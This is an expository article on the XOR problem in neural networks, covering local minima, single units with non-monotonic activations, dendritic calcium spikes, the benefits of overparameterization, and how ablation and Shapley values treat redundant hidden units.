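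Whether training succeeds can also depend on when it updates the weights. With all weights at zero, the network outputs 0.5 for every input, and the weight changes for the four patterns add up to zero. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers found that training starting from this point made no progress when it summed the changes over all four patterns before applying them, but reached a solution when it updated the weights after each pattern.

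Researchers disagreed for longer about whether a network with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output has local minima. Rumelhart and colleagues believed they had seen one, and in 1991 Lisboa and Perantonis claimed to have found several kinds. Bland tested Lisboa and Perantonis's five examples with a program that looks for a path to a solution along which the error never rises, and he found such a path in every case. One of the examples has the same pattern as the failed runs of 1986, with two outputs correct and two at 0.5. Its error hardly changed after 100,000 more iterations of backpropagation, yet downhill paths led from nearby points to two different solutions.

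He also started backpropagation from one representative of each of the 2,744 combinations. Sixteen were already solutions, 408 reached one, and the other 85% failed. His program could find a path to a solution from every point where a failed run ended. He concluded that the surface has exactly sixteen minima, all of them solutions. His results are strong numerical evidence for this but not a proof, because the program moved in small discrete steps from a limited number of points.

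Most of the starting weights behind the 85% were large, so the units were already almost fully on or off. The figure therefore doesn't show that backpropagation usually fails on XOR. In one example, both hidden units were close to 0 for all inputs and the output was close to 1. The factor $o(1-o)$ was below 0.00001, and the weights did not change. In an earlier experiment that Bland cites, no run failed with random starting weights between −1 and 1, while half failed with weights between −5 and 5.

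Backpropagation misses the downhill paths because it follows the steepest slope. On a plateau, this usually makes all the weights larger, which reduces the error by less and less. The path to a solution is almost level at first and often curves, with some weights moving away from their final values before coming back. Bland argued that momentum, the usual remedy, can make the problem worse because it favours moving in a straight line.

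In *XOR has no local minima*, Hamey (1998) proved the claim in the title by considering the trajectories along which training might escape from a supposed minimum. A year later, in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved that there are regions of local minima in which at least one hidden unit is saturated (completely on or off) for at least two patterns. The apparent conflict with Hamey comes partly from their definition, which counts a point as a local minimum even if its neighbours have the same error. They also proved that a strictly descending path to zero error exists from every finite point, so the regions must lie at infinite weights, where a sigmoid is fully saturated. Rounding 0.9999999 to 1 can make them appear at finite weights, which fits their observation that experiments with higher numerical precision find fewer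 "local minima".

Changing the function that the network minimises can change whether local minima exist. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) cites a study that found local minima for XOR, and more of them with larger hidden layers. That study varied a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty may make the loss rise along a path where it would otherwise keep falling as the weights grow, so the study's result need not conflict with the proofs.

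### A network that stays at 75%

In one informal experiment, a network with two sigmoid hidden units kept getting only three of the four XOR cases right, even after the experimenters adjusted the training settings. With a third hidden unit, it got all four right on the first run. This can seem to show that two units are too few, or that the smaller network was stuck in a local minimum.

The network had the same wiring as Bland's, with no direct connections, so two hidden units were enough in principle. The experimenters trained the two-unit network 100 times, and some runs succeeded. The successful networks combined a NAND unit ("not both") with a NOR unit ("neither"), which is one of Bland's eight designs. The experimenters could also remove one hidden unit from a trained three-unit network without losing accuracy.

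In the networks that stayed at 75%, both hidden units had become NOR units. Two NOR units can only distinguish (0, 0) from the other three inputs. The correct answer is 1 for two of these three and 0 for the third, so the best single output for all three is about 2/3. That rounds to 1 and gives 75% accuracy. While both hidden units respond this way, no change to the output weights can raise the accuracy.

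Lisboa and Perantonis had listed this pattern of outputs among their local minima. Bland found that backpropagation did not reach a solution from their example, although downhill paths led from it to five different solutions. A network can therefore stay at 75% for a very long time without being in a local minimum. Bland's larger experiment also suggests that networks often get stuck here, since backpropagation reached XOR from only 144 of the 576 combinations that began with three cases right.

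The experiment minimised cross-entropy instead of squared error, a difference from Bland's that could matter. Cross-entropy removes the factor $o(1-o)$ from the output unit's error signal, so an output that is confidently wrong still produces a strong signal. But the factor $h_j(1-h_j)$ remains, so saturated hidden units still learn slowly.

The experimenters did not report how long they trained their networks, but the runs probably ended far from convergence. Even with three hidden units and all four answers right, the cross-entropy was usually between 0.3 and 0.6. A network that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and larger weights should have brought a correct network's score close to 0. The experimenters suspected vanishing error signals and did not rule out a bug. Other small XOR networks have needed far more training than the 558 passes of 1986. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural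 Network* (2025), a sigmoid network with two hidden units began to converge only after about 70,000 epochs.

A third hidden unit probably helps because it gives training another chance to find two units that single out opposite corners, but it does not guarantee success. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, found a region of local minima with nonzero error in a network with three hidden units. This contradicted an earlier claim that three hidden units were enough to rule out such minima for four training patterns.

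## Single units that compute XOR alone

The limit that *Perceptrons* made famous applies only to units whose response never reverses direction as the weighted sum grows. If both weights are 1, the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ is 0, 1 or 2, and a unit with the activation function

$$\varphi(s) = 1 - (s-1)^2$$

outputs 0, 1, 0 and computes XOR without any hidden layer.

This unit still adds its inputs in the ordinary way, and the squaring produces the product $x_1x_2$. The function expands to $2s - s^2$, the parabola from Minsky and Papert's proof. Because 0 and 1 are their own squares, $s^2$ equals $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, so the output is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$.

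A unit whose response reverses direction once can compute XOR of two inputs but not of three. The table compares a threshold unit, a unit with a parabolic response, a unit that turns on only when the sum of its inputs falls within a band, and a unit with a wave-shaped response. All weights are 1.

| $s$ | Threshold at 0.5 | $1-(s-1)^2$ | On between 0.5 and 1.5 | $(1-\cos \pi s)/2$ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
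| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The wave computes parity for any number of inputs, but no choice of weights lets the band unit compute it for three. Suppose the weighted sums of the odd inputs run from $m$ to $M$, with average $c$. Flipping all three bits turns each odd input into an even one and reflects its sum about $c$, so the even inputs include the sums $2c - M$ and $2c - m$. The band must contain $m$ and $M$ but exclude these two sums. Since $c$ lies between $m$ and $M$, this requires $2c - M < m$ and $2c - m > M$. These conditions contradict each other, because the first gives $2c < m + M$ and the second gives $2c > m + M$.

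### The modular neuron

Adler, Bhanot and Weckel, in *Study of a New Neuron* (1994), analysed a band unit that they called the *modular neuron*, after the modulus, or absolute value. It outputs 1 when

$$\Big|\sum_j w_j x_j - u\Big| \le t,$$

where $u$ is the centre of the band and $t$ is half its width. With weights of 1, $u = 1$ and $t = 0.5$, it computes XOR. Instead of a single dividing line, it has two parallel lines and turns on between them. For XOR, the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie between the lines and the other two lie outside.

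The absolute value comes from the hardware Adler and his colleagues had in mind. In one design, the inputs are alternating currents that are in step. The circuit adds them and measures the size of the combined oscillation, which is the same whether the sum is positive or negative.

An optical version adds light waves and measures their intensity, which is the square of the combined amplitude. With weights of 1 and −1, the intensity is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which is again $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ for binary inputs. Either wave alone produces light, but the waves cancel when both are present.

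A more flexible unit can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so it may do worse on new data. Adler and colleagues argue that the modular neuron avoids this problem because it has the same *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension* as an ordinary unit. This dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a unit can divide into two classes in every possible way, and it is $N + 1$ for an ordinary unit with $N$ inputs.

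The proof shows only that the modular neuron cannot divide one particular arrangement of $N + 2$ points in every way, but it needs to show this for all such arrangements. The corners of the square are a counterexample for two inputs. A modular neuron with a very wide band can imitate an ordinary unit, so it can compute the 14 linearly separable functions. It can also compute XOR and XNOR, so it divides the four corners in all 16 ways, and its VC dimension is at least 4 instead of 3.

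The extra flexibility did little harm in their experiments. They used 24 measurements from a milling machine and 2,766 images of stars and galaxies, holding out half of each data set for testing. The modular networks did about as well as the ordinary ones. For example, they were slightly better at recognising stars and slightly worse at recognising galaxies.

### A network that adds with waves

The activation function can also influence which solution a multi-unit network finds. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a small network that learned to add two eight-bit numbers. In a digital adder, each digit of the result is the XOR of two input digits and a carry from the previous position. The developer expected the network to learn a similar circuit of logic gates, and thought it might need eight layers to pass the carries along.

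The first layer used an activation function called Ameo, which the developer designed for binary logic. It looks like one period of a flattened sine wave, and a single Ameo unit can compute any function of two binary inputs, including XOR. The later layers used tanh, an S-shaped function that only rises. Three layers of 12, 10 and 8 units, with 422 parameters in total, were enough for a perfect solution.

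The weights were hard to read at first. The developer noticed that many were close to round values such as 0.5 or −0.25, and repeatedly rounded these during training while letting the network adjust. A pattern then appeared in the first layer, where the weights roughly doubled from one binary digit to the next and corresponding digits of the two numbers mostly had weights of the same size. A unit with such weights handles the carries by turning the digits into ordinary quantities and adding them before it applies its activation function.

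The activation function then has to turn the sum back into binary digits. As you count up, the last binary digit repeats every two numbers, the next every four, and so on. The first-layer units produced waves with different periods, including 4, 8 and 32. The network computed some digits of the result almost entirely with one of these units, and others by combining several waves. The tanh layers routed these signals to the outputs and pushed them towards −1 or 1.

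The units could have served as XOR gates, but the network used them for something else. The developer got much the same solution after replacing Ameo with a sine function, which suggests that the wave shape mattered more than the exact formula. But the post includes no comparison with a network whose first layer used a function that only rises, so it does not show that such a network would have found a different method. The task also mattered, since the developer had seen networks learn logic gates on other problems.

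### Calcium spikes in human dendrites

Biological neurons may also have a response that rises and falls. A neuron receives most of its inputs on branches called *dendrites*, which lead to the cell body, or *soma*. In the textbook account, the soma adds up these inputs, and the neuron fires an electrical pulse, or *action potential*, if the total is high enough. A stronger input doesn't make the pulse larger.

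In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) found a different kind of spike in the dendrites. They used brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours, and placed one electrode in a neuron's soma and another in a dendrite. Current injected far from the soma often produced spikes that began in the dendrite. Blocking calcium channels stopped these spikes, but blocking sodium channels did not.

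These calcium spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them, and shrank as it increased. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to recordings from 12 dendrites. On this curve, the spike falls to about 37% of its full size when the current is 39% above the threshold, and to about 8% at twice the threshold. If each of two inputs alone supplied just enough current to trigger a spike, both together would almost abolish it.

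The effect on the neuron's output was less consistent. In 20 of 37 cells, the calcium spikes stayed in the dendrite and did not make the soma fire. The 12 dendrites used for the fitted curve all had spikes of this kind. Among another 12 cells, whose dendrites spiked repeatedly and could make the soma fire, only four fired less when the dendritic current increased. One of the four fired at 260 and 275 picoamperes but not at the weaker or stronger currents tested, so it behaved like a band unit, at least for current from a single electrode.

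XOR appeared only in a computer model. Gidon and colleagues reconstructed a neuron's shape and gave the model two input pathways, X and Y, each with 25 excitatory synapses on the same part of a dendrite. Either pathway alone triggered a large calcium spike, while both together triggered a much smaller one. But the researchers had written the model's equations so that the spike shrinks when input is stronger. The simulation shows that a dendrite with this property could compute XOR under suitable conditions, but not whether a real neuron ever does.

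Whether the dendrite computes XOR depends partly on the level of inhibition. When both pathways were active, adding 20 inhibitory synapses to the model restored the large spike by bringing the voltage back into the range where the spike is strong. With that inhibition, the dendrite would no longer compute XOR.

### Later support and doubts

Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, called the recordings ground-breaking but said the dendrites could compute XOR "in principle". They also pointed out that Gidon and colleagues found human dendrites to be more excitable than those of rodents, whereas another group had found human dendrites in a deeper layer of the cortex to be less excitable than those of rats. It is hard to tell what causes such discrepancies because the cell types differ, and human samples are rare and come from patients with different diseases and histories.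 Some later descriptions are less careful. The review *Local processors* calls the human calcium spike "capable of implementing" XOR within one dendritic branch, without separating the recordings from the model.

Magó, Kis and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct dendritic Ca2+ spike forms produce opposing input-output transformations*, found similar spikes in rat neurons from CA3, a part of the hippocampus. As in the human cells, the spikes shrank as the current increased, though somewhat more slowly. In 6 of 12 dendrites, they triggered action potentials only within a limited range of input strengths. The team could also produce the spikes by releasing the neurotransmitter glutamate at 20 points along a dendrite, which resembles natural input more closely than current from an electrode does. These results make the non-monotonic response more credible and show that it isn't unique to humans.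 But they didn't test XOR, which would require applying two separate inputs, alone and together.

Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested whether a simulated neuron could compute XOR on two input pathways. They counted a run as successful if each pathway alone made the neuron spike and both together did not. When the synapses were active at random times, 18 to 20 of every 20 runs succeeded, at the dendrite in some configurations and at the soma in another. Strong combined input held the voltage so high that the neuron could not produce separate spikes. When all the synapses were active at the same moment, XOR failed because the voltage fell again too quickly.

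These simulations use the 2020 model's equations for the calcium spike, so they are not independent evidence that real dendrites follow those equations. Li and colleagues say the full response still needs testing in biological neurons. The neuron's output also depends on the strength of each input. In one configuration, 140 synapses made the soma fire when each was active ten times per second on average, but silenced it at 40 times per second. A single strong pathway can therefore have the same effect as two moderate ones, so the neuron computes XOR only if "on" means an input within a limited range.

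### What counts as one unit

The finding attracted attention partly because people thought a single neuron couldn't compute XOR. Neuroscientists already had a reason to doubt this. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* recounts how Bartlett Mel and Yiota Poirazi had come to see a neuron as a two-layer network, in which the dendrites act like hidden units with their own thresholds and the soma combines their outputs.

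Poirazi, who worked on the 2020 model, already knew that two dendrites could compute XOR together. Fitch's *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023) lists a suitable mechanism among those known by the 1990s. Inhibition can make part of a dendritic tree respond to one input only if another is absent. One dendrite could then detect "$x_1$ but not $x_2$", another could detect "$x_2$ but not $x_1$", and the soma could fire if either dendrite responded. This is the second of Bland's two strategies for networks with two hidden units. The 2020 model added a way for a single dendritic compartment to do the whole task. Poirazi wondered why a neuron would need such a complicated part if two simpler dendrites were enough.

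The modular neuron raises the same question in a form that is easier to work out. Its XOR response equals the difference between two ordinary threshold responses:

$$[\,0.5 \le s \le 1.5\,] = [\,s \ge 0.5\,] - [\,s > 1.5\,],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first bracket is an "at least one" unit and the second is a "both" unit, so this is Grosse's network inside one unit. To train the modular neuron by backpropagation, Adler and colleagues replace its sharp band with the difference of two sigmoids.

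The same computation can therefore look like the work of one unit or two, depending on what is ablated. Setting the whole modular neuron to zero makes the output constant, so only two of the four cases are correct and one unit appears to do everything. Removing its thresholds one at a time has the same effect as removing the hidden units of Grosse's network one at a time, so two units appear to do different parts of the task.

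Counting parameters avoids some of this ambiguity. A modular neuron with two inputs has four parameters (two weights, the centre of the band and its width), compared with seven or nine for the smallest ordinary networks. It needs fewer because both thresholds use the same weighted sum and their effects on the output are fixed in advance.

Saying that one unit solves XOR means little unless there is a limit on how complex the unit can be. Adler and colleagues considered the objection that one might as well make every neuron a complete computer chip, and proposed that a unit's internal processing should be no more complex than all of its input connections combined. Under this rule, a unit with thousands of inputs could be far more complex than a threshold unit. Fitch thinks biological neurons are that much more complex, and compares the processing capacity of one neuron to that of a whole artificial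 network from the 1990s.

Artificial networks usually avoid the problem by the convention that each unit has one weighted sum and one activation function. But counting units is then a fair way to compare the sizes of networks only if their activation functions are similar. Adler and colleagues calculated that modular neurons could halve the number of first-layer units in a standard construction for approximating functions. Each modular neuron would replace a pair of threshold units, so the number of thresholds would stay the same.

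## Networks with more hidden units than XOR needs

Extra hidden units often make XOR easier to learn, as Chauvin's experiments showed, but they also make the trained network harder to explain. Several units can end up with the same response, so the effect of removing one depends on how much the others contribute.

### Why larger networks succeed more often

Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, proved that extra units help in one simple design. The inputs are 1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. The output should be positive when the inputs agree and negative when they differ, which is XOR with the answers swapped. The hidden units are ReLUs without biases. Half of them add to the output and half subtract from it, with output weights fixed at 1 and −1. With $k$ units of each kind, the output is

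$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\max(0,\; w_i\cdot x) - \max(0,\; u_i\cdot x)\Big],$$

and training changes only the incoming weights $w_i$ and $u_i$.

This design needs at least four hidden units ($k = 2$). Without a bias, a unit's weighted sum at (−1, −1) is the negative of its sum at (1, 1), so no unit can be on for both. The network needs a separate adding unit for each of these inputs and, for the same reason, a separate subtracting unit for each of the two mixed inputs.

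Training fails with at least 75% probability when $k = 2$ and succeeds with at least 99.7% probability when $k > 16$. Brutzkus and Globerson attribute the difference to *exploration at initialization*. An input changes a ReLU unit's weights only if it turns the unit on. Suppose both adding units start out on for (1, 1) and off for (−1, −1). Training on (1, 1) moves their weights further away from (−1, −1), and training on the mixed inputs moves them at right angles to (−1, −1). Neither unit ever turns on for (−1, −1), so the output there can never become positive.

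Each adding unit starts on one side or the other with equal probability, so two of them cover both sides half the time. The same holds for the subtracting units, so all four inputs have a unit 25% of the time. With $k$ units of each type, the chance is $(1 - 2^{1-k})^2$, or 77% for $k = 4$ and 98% for $k = 8$. If coverage is all that matters, as the argument for $k = 2$ suggests, 16 hidden units bring most of the benefit. The word "exploration" overstates this effect, because the units do not search for anything and a larger network just has more random starting points.

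The second mechanism is *clustering*. At every step where the output for (1, 1) is still below 1, all adding units that are on for (1, 1) receive the same push towards it. After $t$ steps, the weights of such a unit are

$$w(t) = w(0) + a(t)\,\eta\,(1, 1) + \text{a small remainder},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $a(t)$ counts those steps. The starting weights $w(0)$ are tiny, so the shared term soon dominates and the units point in nearly the same direction. When Brutzkus and Globerson trained a network with $k = 50$, its 100 hidden units gathered around four directions, one for each input.

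If the units in a group were exact copies, any one of them could give the right answer without the others, which would serve as backups. This is because only one group would respond to each input, and the sign of the output gives the answer. In a real trained network, small leftover responses from other groups might outweigh the response of a single remaining unit. The units in a group also share the load of producing the output's size, which training pushes to at least 1, so removing any one of them lowers it.

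The 75% failure rate applies to this design, not to small XOR networks in general. Rumelhart and colleagues' small sigmoid networks almost always succeeded. Their units had biases and trainable output weights, and a sigmoid always passes back at least a weak error signal. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers reached a similar conclusion to Brutzkus and Globerson's in 1996, for a sigmoid network with one hidden unit, although Brutzkus and Globerson present their result as the first proof that gradient descent converges on XOR. Brutzkus and Globerson's theorem also wrongly limits the number of training steps to about 22 for $k = 50$, however small the learning rate. The argument for eventual convergence still holds without that limit.

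### Fitting the training data with too few detectors

XOR has only four inputs, so a network that learns all of them in training has no unseen inputs to generalize to. To study generalization, Brutzkus and Globerson extended the task to lists of pairs, where the answer is "yes" if the two members of at least one pair agree. Their network applies the same hidden units to every pair and keeps each unit's strongest response.

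They then built a misleading training set of 12 lists. Every "yes" list contained all four possible pairs, and every "no" list contained both mixed pairs. A network can fit this set by detecting only (1, 1) and one of the mixed pairs, but it will then misclassify a new list whose only matching pair is (−1, −1). A network with $k = 2$ learned this incomplete rule, while one with $k = 100$ learned the full rule. They proved that on such data the small network fits the training set but learns a wrong rule with probability at least 68%, whereas networks with $k \ge 120$ learn the right rule with probability above 99%.

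The large network's advantage depends on the data. If 98% of the lists in each class are the misleading kind, the large network needs at most 2 examples to be reliable, while the small one needs at least 129. If the share is 70% or less, the theorem doesn't guarantee any advantage.

A test on handwritten digits suggests that much of a large network is unnecessary once training is over. Brutzkus and Globerson trained an image network with 120 filters (units that each detect one small pattern anywhere in the image), grouped the filters into four clusters, and used the four cluster centres as the filters of a smaller network. After they trained its output layer and the filters' biases, the small network did nearly as well as the large one. A four-filter network trained from a random start did worse.

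### What later theory adds

Later proofs cover noisy, high-dimensional versions of XOR. In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023), the data form four clusters, and opposite clusters share a class. After one training step, the network behaves like a linear classifier. It classifies the whole training set correctly, because a linear classifier can fit any labels when the points are nearly at right angles to one another, but it is wrong half the time on new data. The network generalizes later, once the adding units line up with the two clusters of one class and the subtracting units with those of the other. Clustering therefore also happens with noisy data, but training accuracy can't be used to detect when, because it is perfect from the first step.

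*Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2023) also finds that the network's initial state determines the direction in which it learns the signal. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) divides learning into two phases, finding useful features and then tuning them, and argues that this process needs close to the minimum number of examples.

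Extra units can slow training on some tasks. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (2023) trains a network of several ReLU units to imitate a single one. Training still succeeds, but the error after $t$ steps is proportional to $1/t^3$, so each thousandfold reduction takes ten times as many steps as the one before. Extra units help with XOR because it needs several different detectors, and a small network may start without one of them. This is much less likely when a task needs only one detector.

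### Two ways to copy a unit

A small example shows what copies do to an ablation experiment. In the network with two ReLU hidden units, $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, the unit $h_1$ adds up the inputs, $h_2$ turns on only for (1, 1), and the answer is 1 if $y$ exceeds 0.5. Now add an exact copy of $h_2$, called $h_2'$, and consider two choices of output weights:

$$y = h_1 - h_2 - h_2' \qquad\text{or}\qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2 - 2h_2'.$$

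Both networks compute XOR.

| Removed | Cases right with weights 1, −1, −1 | Cases right with weights 1, −2, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 4 |
| one copy | 3 | 4 |
| both copies | 3 | 3 |
| $h_1$ | 2 | 2 |

The copies matter only at (1, 1), where $h_1$ is 2 and each copy is 1. Together they must subtract at least 1.5 to bring $y$ down to 0.5 or less. In the first network, each copy has a weight of −1 and subtracts only 1, so the network needs more than one copy. In the second, each copy has a weight of −2 and subtracts enough by itself, so the copies are backups for each other. The hidden units' incoming weights and activations are the same in both networks.

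In an intermediate case, with ten copies at a weight of −0.2 each, the network still computes XOR after losing any two copies but not after losing any three. No single copy is necessary or sufficient, and an experimenter who removed copies only one or two at a time would conclude that none of them does anything.

### Joint damage and two meanings of "redundancy"

Researchers often look for redundancy by removing two units together and comparing the damage with the sum of the damages from removing each alone. The two networks above give opposite results. Removing both load-sharing copies or both backups makes the network get one case wrong, but the damages from removing each unit alone add up to two cases for the copies and zero for the backups.

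| Pair of units | Damage from each alone | Joint damage | Joint damage compared with sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the original network | 2 and 1 | 2 | smaller |
| Load-sharing copies | 1 and 1 | 1 | smaller |
| Backup copies | 0 and 0 | 1 | larger |
| Two of three backup copies | 0 and 0 | 0 | equal |

These differences come from the threshold. The output unit adds its inputs, so the change in $y$ after a joint removal always equals the sum of the changes after the single removals. Whether damage appears to add up therefore depends on what the experimenter measures and, in deeper networks, on the nonlinear layers that follow.

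Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, call two units redundant when removing both does *larger* damage than the sum of removing each alone, as happens when units back each other up. They trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to recognise handwritten digits, then removed units from the first layer. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. For some pairs, the network misclassified many digits only when both units were missing. For one pair, this happened to more than half of all sixes.

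Such a result shows that the network can work without one of the two units but not without both, but it does not show that the units carry the same information. Two units might detect different strokes of a six, either of which is enough to classify the digit as a six. Meyes and colleagues also found that removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 points, more than the 3.59-point sum of the changes from removing each alone. The units backing each other up cannot explain this improvement, because removing a backup does not make a network more accurate.

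Two studies from 2026 use "redundancy" for the opposite result, a joint damage *smaller* than the sum. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, examines Geneformer, a model trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. He first uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many features of which few are active at a time. He then removes three related features, A, B and C, and measures the effect $d$ on features in a later layer with the ratio

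$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}.$$

The ratio averaged 0.59 for triplets of features from the same biological pathway, compared with 0.74 for pairs in a companion study. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 4,703 of 5,000 measurements and larger in only 7. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed, and that the model contains no logic gates that need several of these features at once.

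The second conclusion does not follow. If a later feature turns on only when A, B and C are all present, removing any one of them switches it off, and removing all three does nothing more. Each single effect then equals the joint effect, so $R$ is 1/3. Kendiukhov rules out this kind of gate, but his measure would count it as strong redundancy. Features that back each other up would push $R$ above 1, which he classifies as synergy. The features in each triplet also came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an early one may act through a later one. If so, removing both would do no more damage than removing either one, even though neither can replace the other.

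The same problem occurs even in the original XOR network with two hidden units. Its units $h_1$ and $h_2$ have a ratio of 2/3, so they would count as redundant by this measure, although the network needs both.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same convention, but with a difference instead of a ratio. Their small transformer sorts sprays of particles by whether a top quark produced them. They subtract the sum of the single damages from the joint damage and read a negative result as redundancy. For two attention heads in the first layer, the joint damage was 0.73 and the sum was 2.24. The two heads also have very similar average outputs, which seems to support reading them as redundant.

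However, the sums for the different pairs imply that removing one of these heads alone does 1.51 damage and removing the other alone does 0.73. Removing both would then do only about half as much damage as removing the first, and exactly as much as removing the second. The same match occurs in all four pairs of heads that share a layer and in none of the pairs from different layers. It looks as if the program removed only one head of each same-layer pair, perhaps because switching off the second head switched the first back on. If so, the study loses its strongest evidence for redundancy.

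The pairs from different layers do not have this problem, and their joint damage is much closer to the sum of their separate damages. The largest gap is between a joint damage of 2.57 and a sum of 3.01. Rai and Ganguly think the rest of the circuit partly compensates for the missing first-layer head. But their experiments also show that this head influences the later one, so the two may instead be successive steps of one computation.

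Pairwise tests can miss redundancy. If three units can each do the same job, removing any one or two of them does no damage. The joint damage from removing two therefore equals the sum of their individual damages, as it would for two units that play no part in the task. Only removing all three reveals the redundancy. In small networks, researchers can avoid this problem by testing every subset of units.

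### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, combine the results for all subsets into one number per unit. Start with every hidden unit removed, put the units back one at a time in random order, and record how many additional cases the network gets right each time. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give a formula for it that is equivalent to

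$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-1-|S|)!}{p!}\;\Delta_j(S),$$

where $p$ is the number of units, $S$ runs over all sets of units other than $j$, $|S|$ is the number of units in the set, and $\Delta_j(S)$ is the gain in performance when unit $j$ joins that set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ return before $j$.

Without its hidden units, the network with backups, $y = h_1 - 2h_2 - 2h_2'$, always outputs 0 and gets two cases right. If $h_1$ returns first, the network computes OR and gets one more case right. If $h_1$ returns second or third, at least one copy of $h_2$ is already there, and the network gets two more cases right. The value of $h_1$ is its average gain, $(1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 5/3$. A copy adds one correct case only if it returns after $h_1$ and before the other copy. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so each copy has a value of 1/6.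 The three values add up to 2, the number of cases the hidden units gain together.

| Network | Shapley value of $h_1$ | Shapley value of each $h_2$ unit | Cases lost by removing $h_1$ | Cases lost by removing one $h_2$ unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, weights 1, −2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Load-sharing, weights 1, −1, −1 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 |
| Backups, weights 1, −2, −2 | 5/3 | 1/6 | 2 | 0 |

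Single ablation gives the backups a score of zero, the same as idle units. Their Shapley values are positive, correctly indicating that they can contribute. But a value of 1/6 could belong to one of several backups or to the only unit that does some minor job.

The values also depend on how the computation is divided among units. The original network and the load-sharing network give the same output for every input, but splitting $h_2$ into two halves raises its total credit from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the credit for $h_1$, even though $h_1$ itself is unchanged.

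Zheng and Raskutti object that Shapley values give credit to variables a model could do without. In one of their examples, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add no information about the outcome, but their Shapley values are still 1/3 and 5/6. They suggest replacing the average with the minimum, so that a variable scores zero if it adds nothing to at least one set of the other variables.

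Their method relies on a condition they call *null monotonicity*, which means that a unit that adds nothing to some set of units also adds nothing to any larger set. The smallest XOR network breaks this condition when performance is the number of cases the network gets right. Restoring $h_2$ alone adds nothing, because the network still always answers 0, but restoring it after $h_1$ adds the last missing case. The minimum contribution of $h_2$ is therefore zero, so the method would discard a unit that the network needs.

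### Finding copies in the weights

Exact copies are also visible in the weights, without ablation. A network with one hidden layer of tanh units is *reducible* if a hidden unit has no effect on the output, is constant, or is the same as another hidden unit up to sign. An experimenter can delete a unit that has no effect, move a constant unit's contribution into the output bias, and merge two copies into one unit whose outgoing weight is the sum of theirs. If the copies have opposite signs, the new weight is the difference instead, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that when none of these steps is possible, no smaller network of this type computes the same function.

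Two ReLU units can be copies even if their weights differ in size, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number only scales its activation. If two units have opposite incoming weights and biases, one computes $\max(0, z)$ and the other computes $\max(0, -z)$. Since $\max(0, -z) = \max(0, z) - z$, the first can replace the second only if something else in the network supplies the linear term $-z$.

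*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* identifies which weights can change without changing the network's function. For each line in the input plane at which ReLU units switch on or off, the function fixes only the total outgoing weight of the units on that line, after correcting for the size of their incoming weights. Any split of this total among the units gives the same function.

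That division determines the result of an ablation. Two copies of $h_2$ with weights of −2 and −2 are backups for each other. If the weights are −4 and 0 instead, the network gives the same output for every possible input, but the first copy is necessary and the second has no effect. With −3 and −1, the first copy is still necessary and the second still removable, although the second now affects the output. Incoming weights can therefore identify copies, but determining whether those copies are backups requires the outgoing weights and the output threshold.

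A network can even need each of two copies while the other is present, yet work the same with both deleted. If we add two more copies of $h_1$ to the original network, with outgoing weights of 3 and −3, their contributions cancel for every input, so deleting both changes nothing. Deleting only the first makes the network wrong on both mixed inputs, and deleting only the second makes it wrong on (1, 1). A search for necessary units would therefore find both.

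Useless units can also distort comparisons of networks' activations. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* starts with a two-unit XOR solution, adds a unit with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicates it and scales up both copies. The network still computes exactly the same function, but the pattern of similarities between its hidden activations for different inputs now closely matches that of a network that solves XOR in another way.

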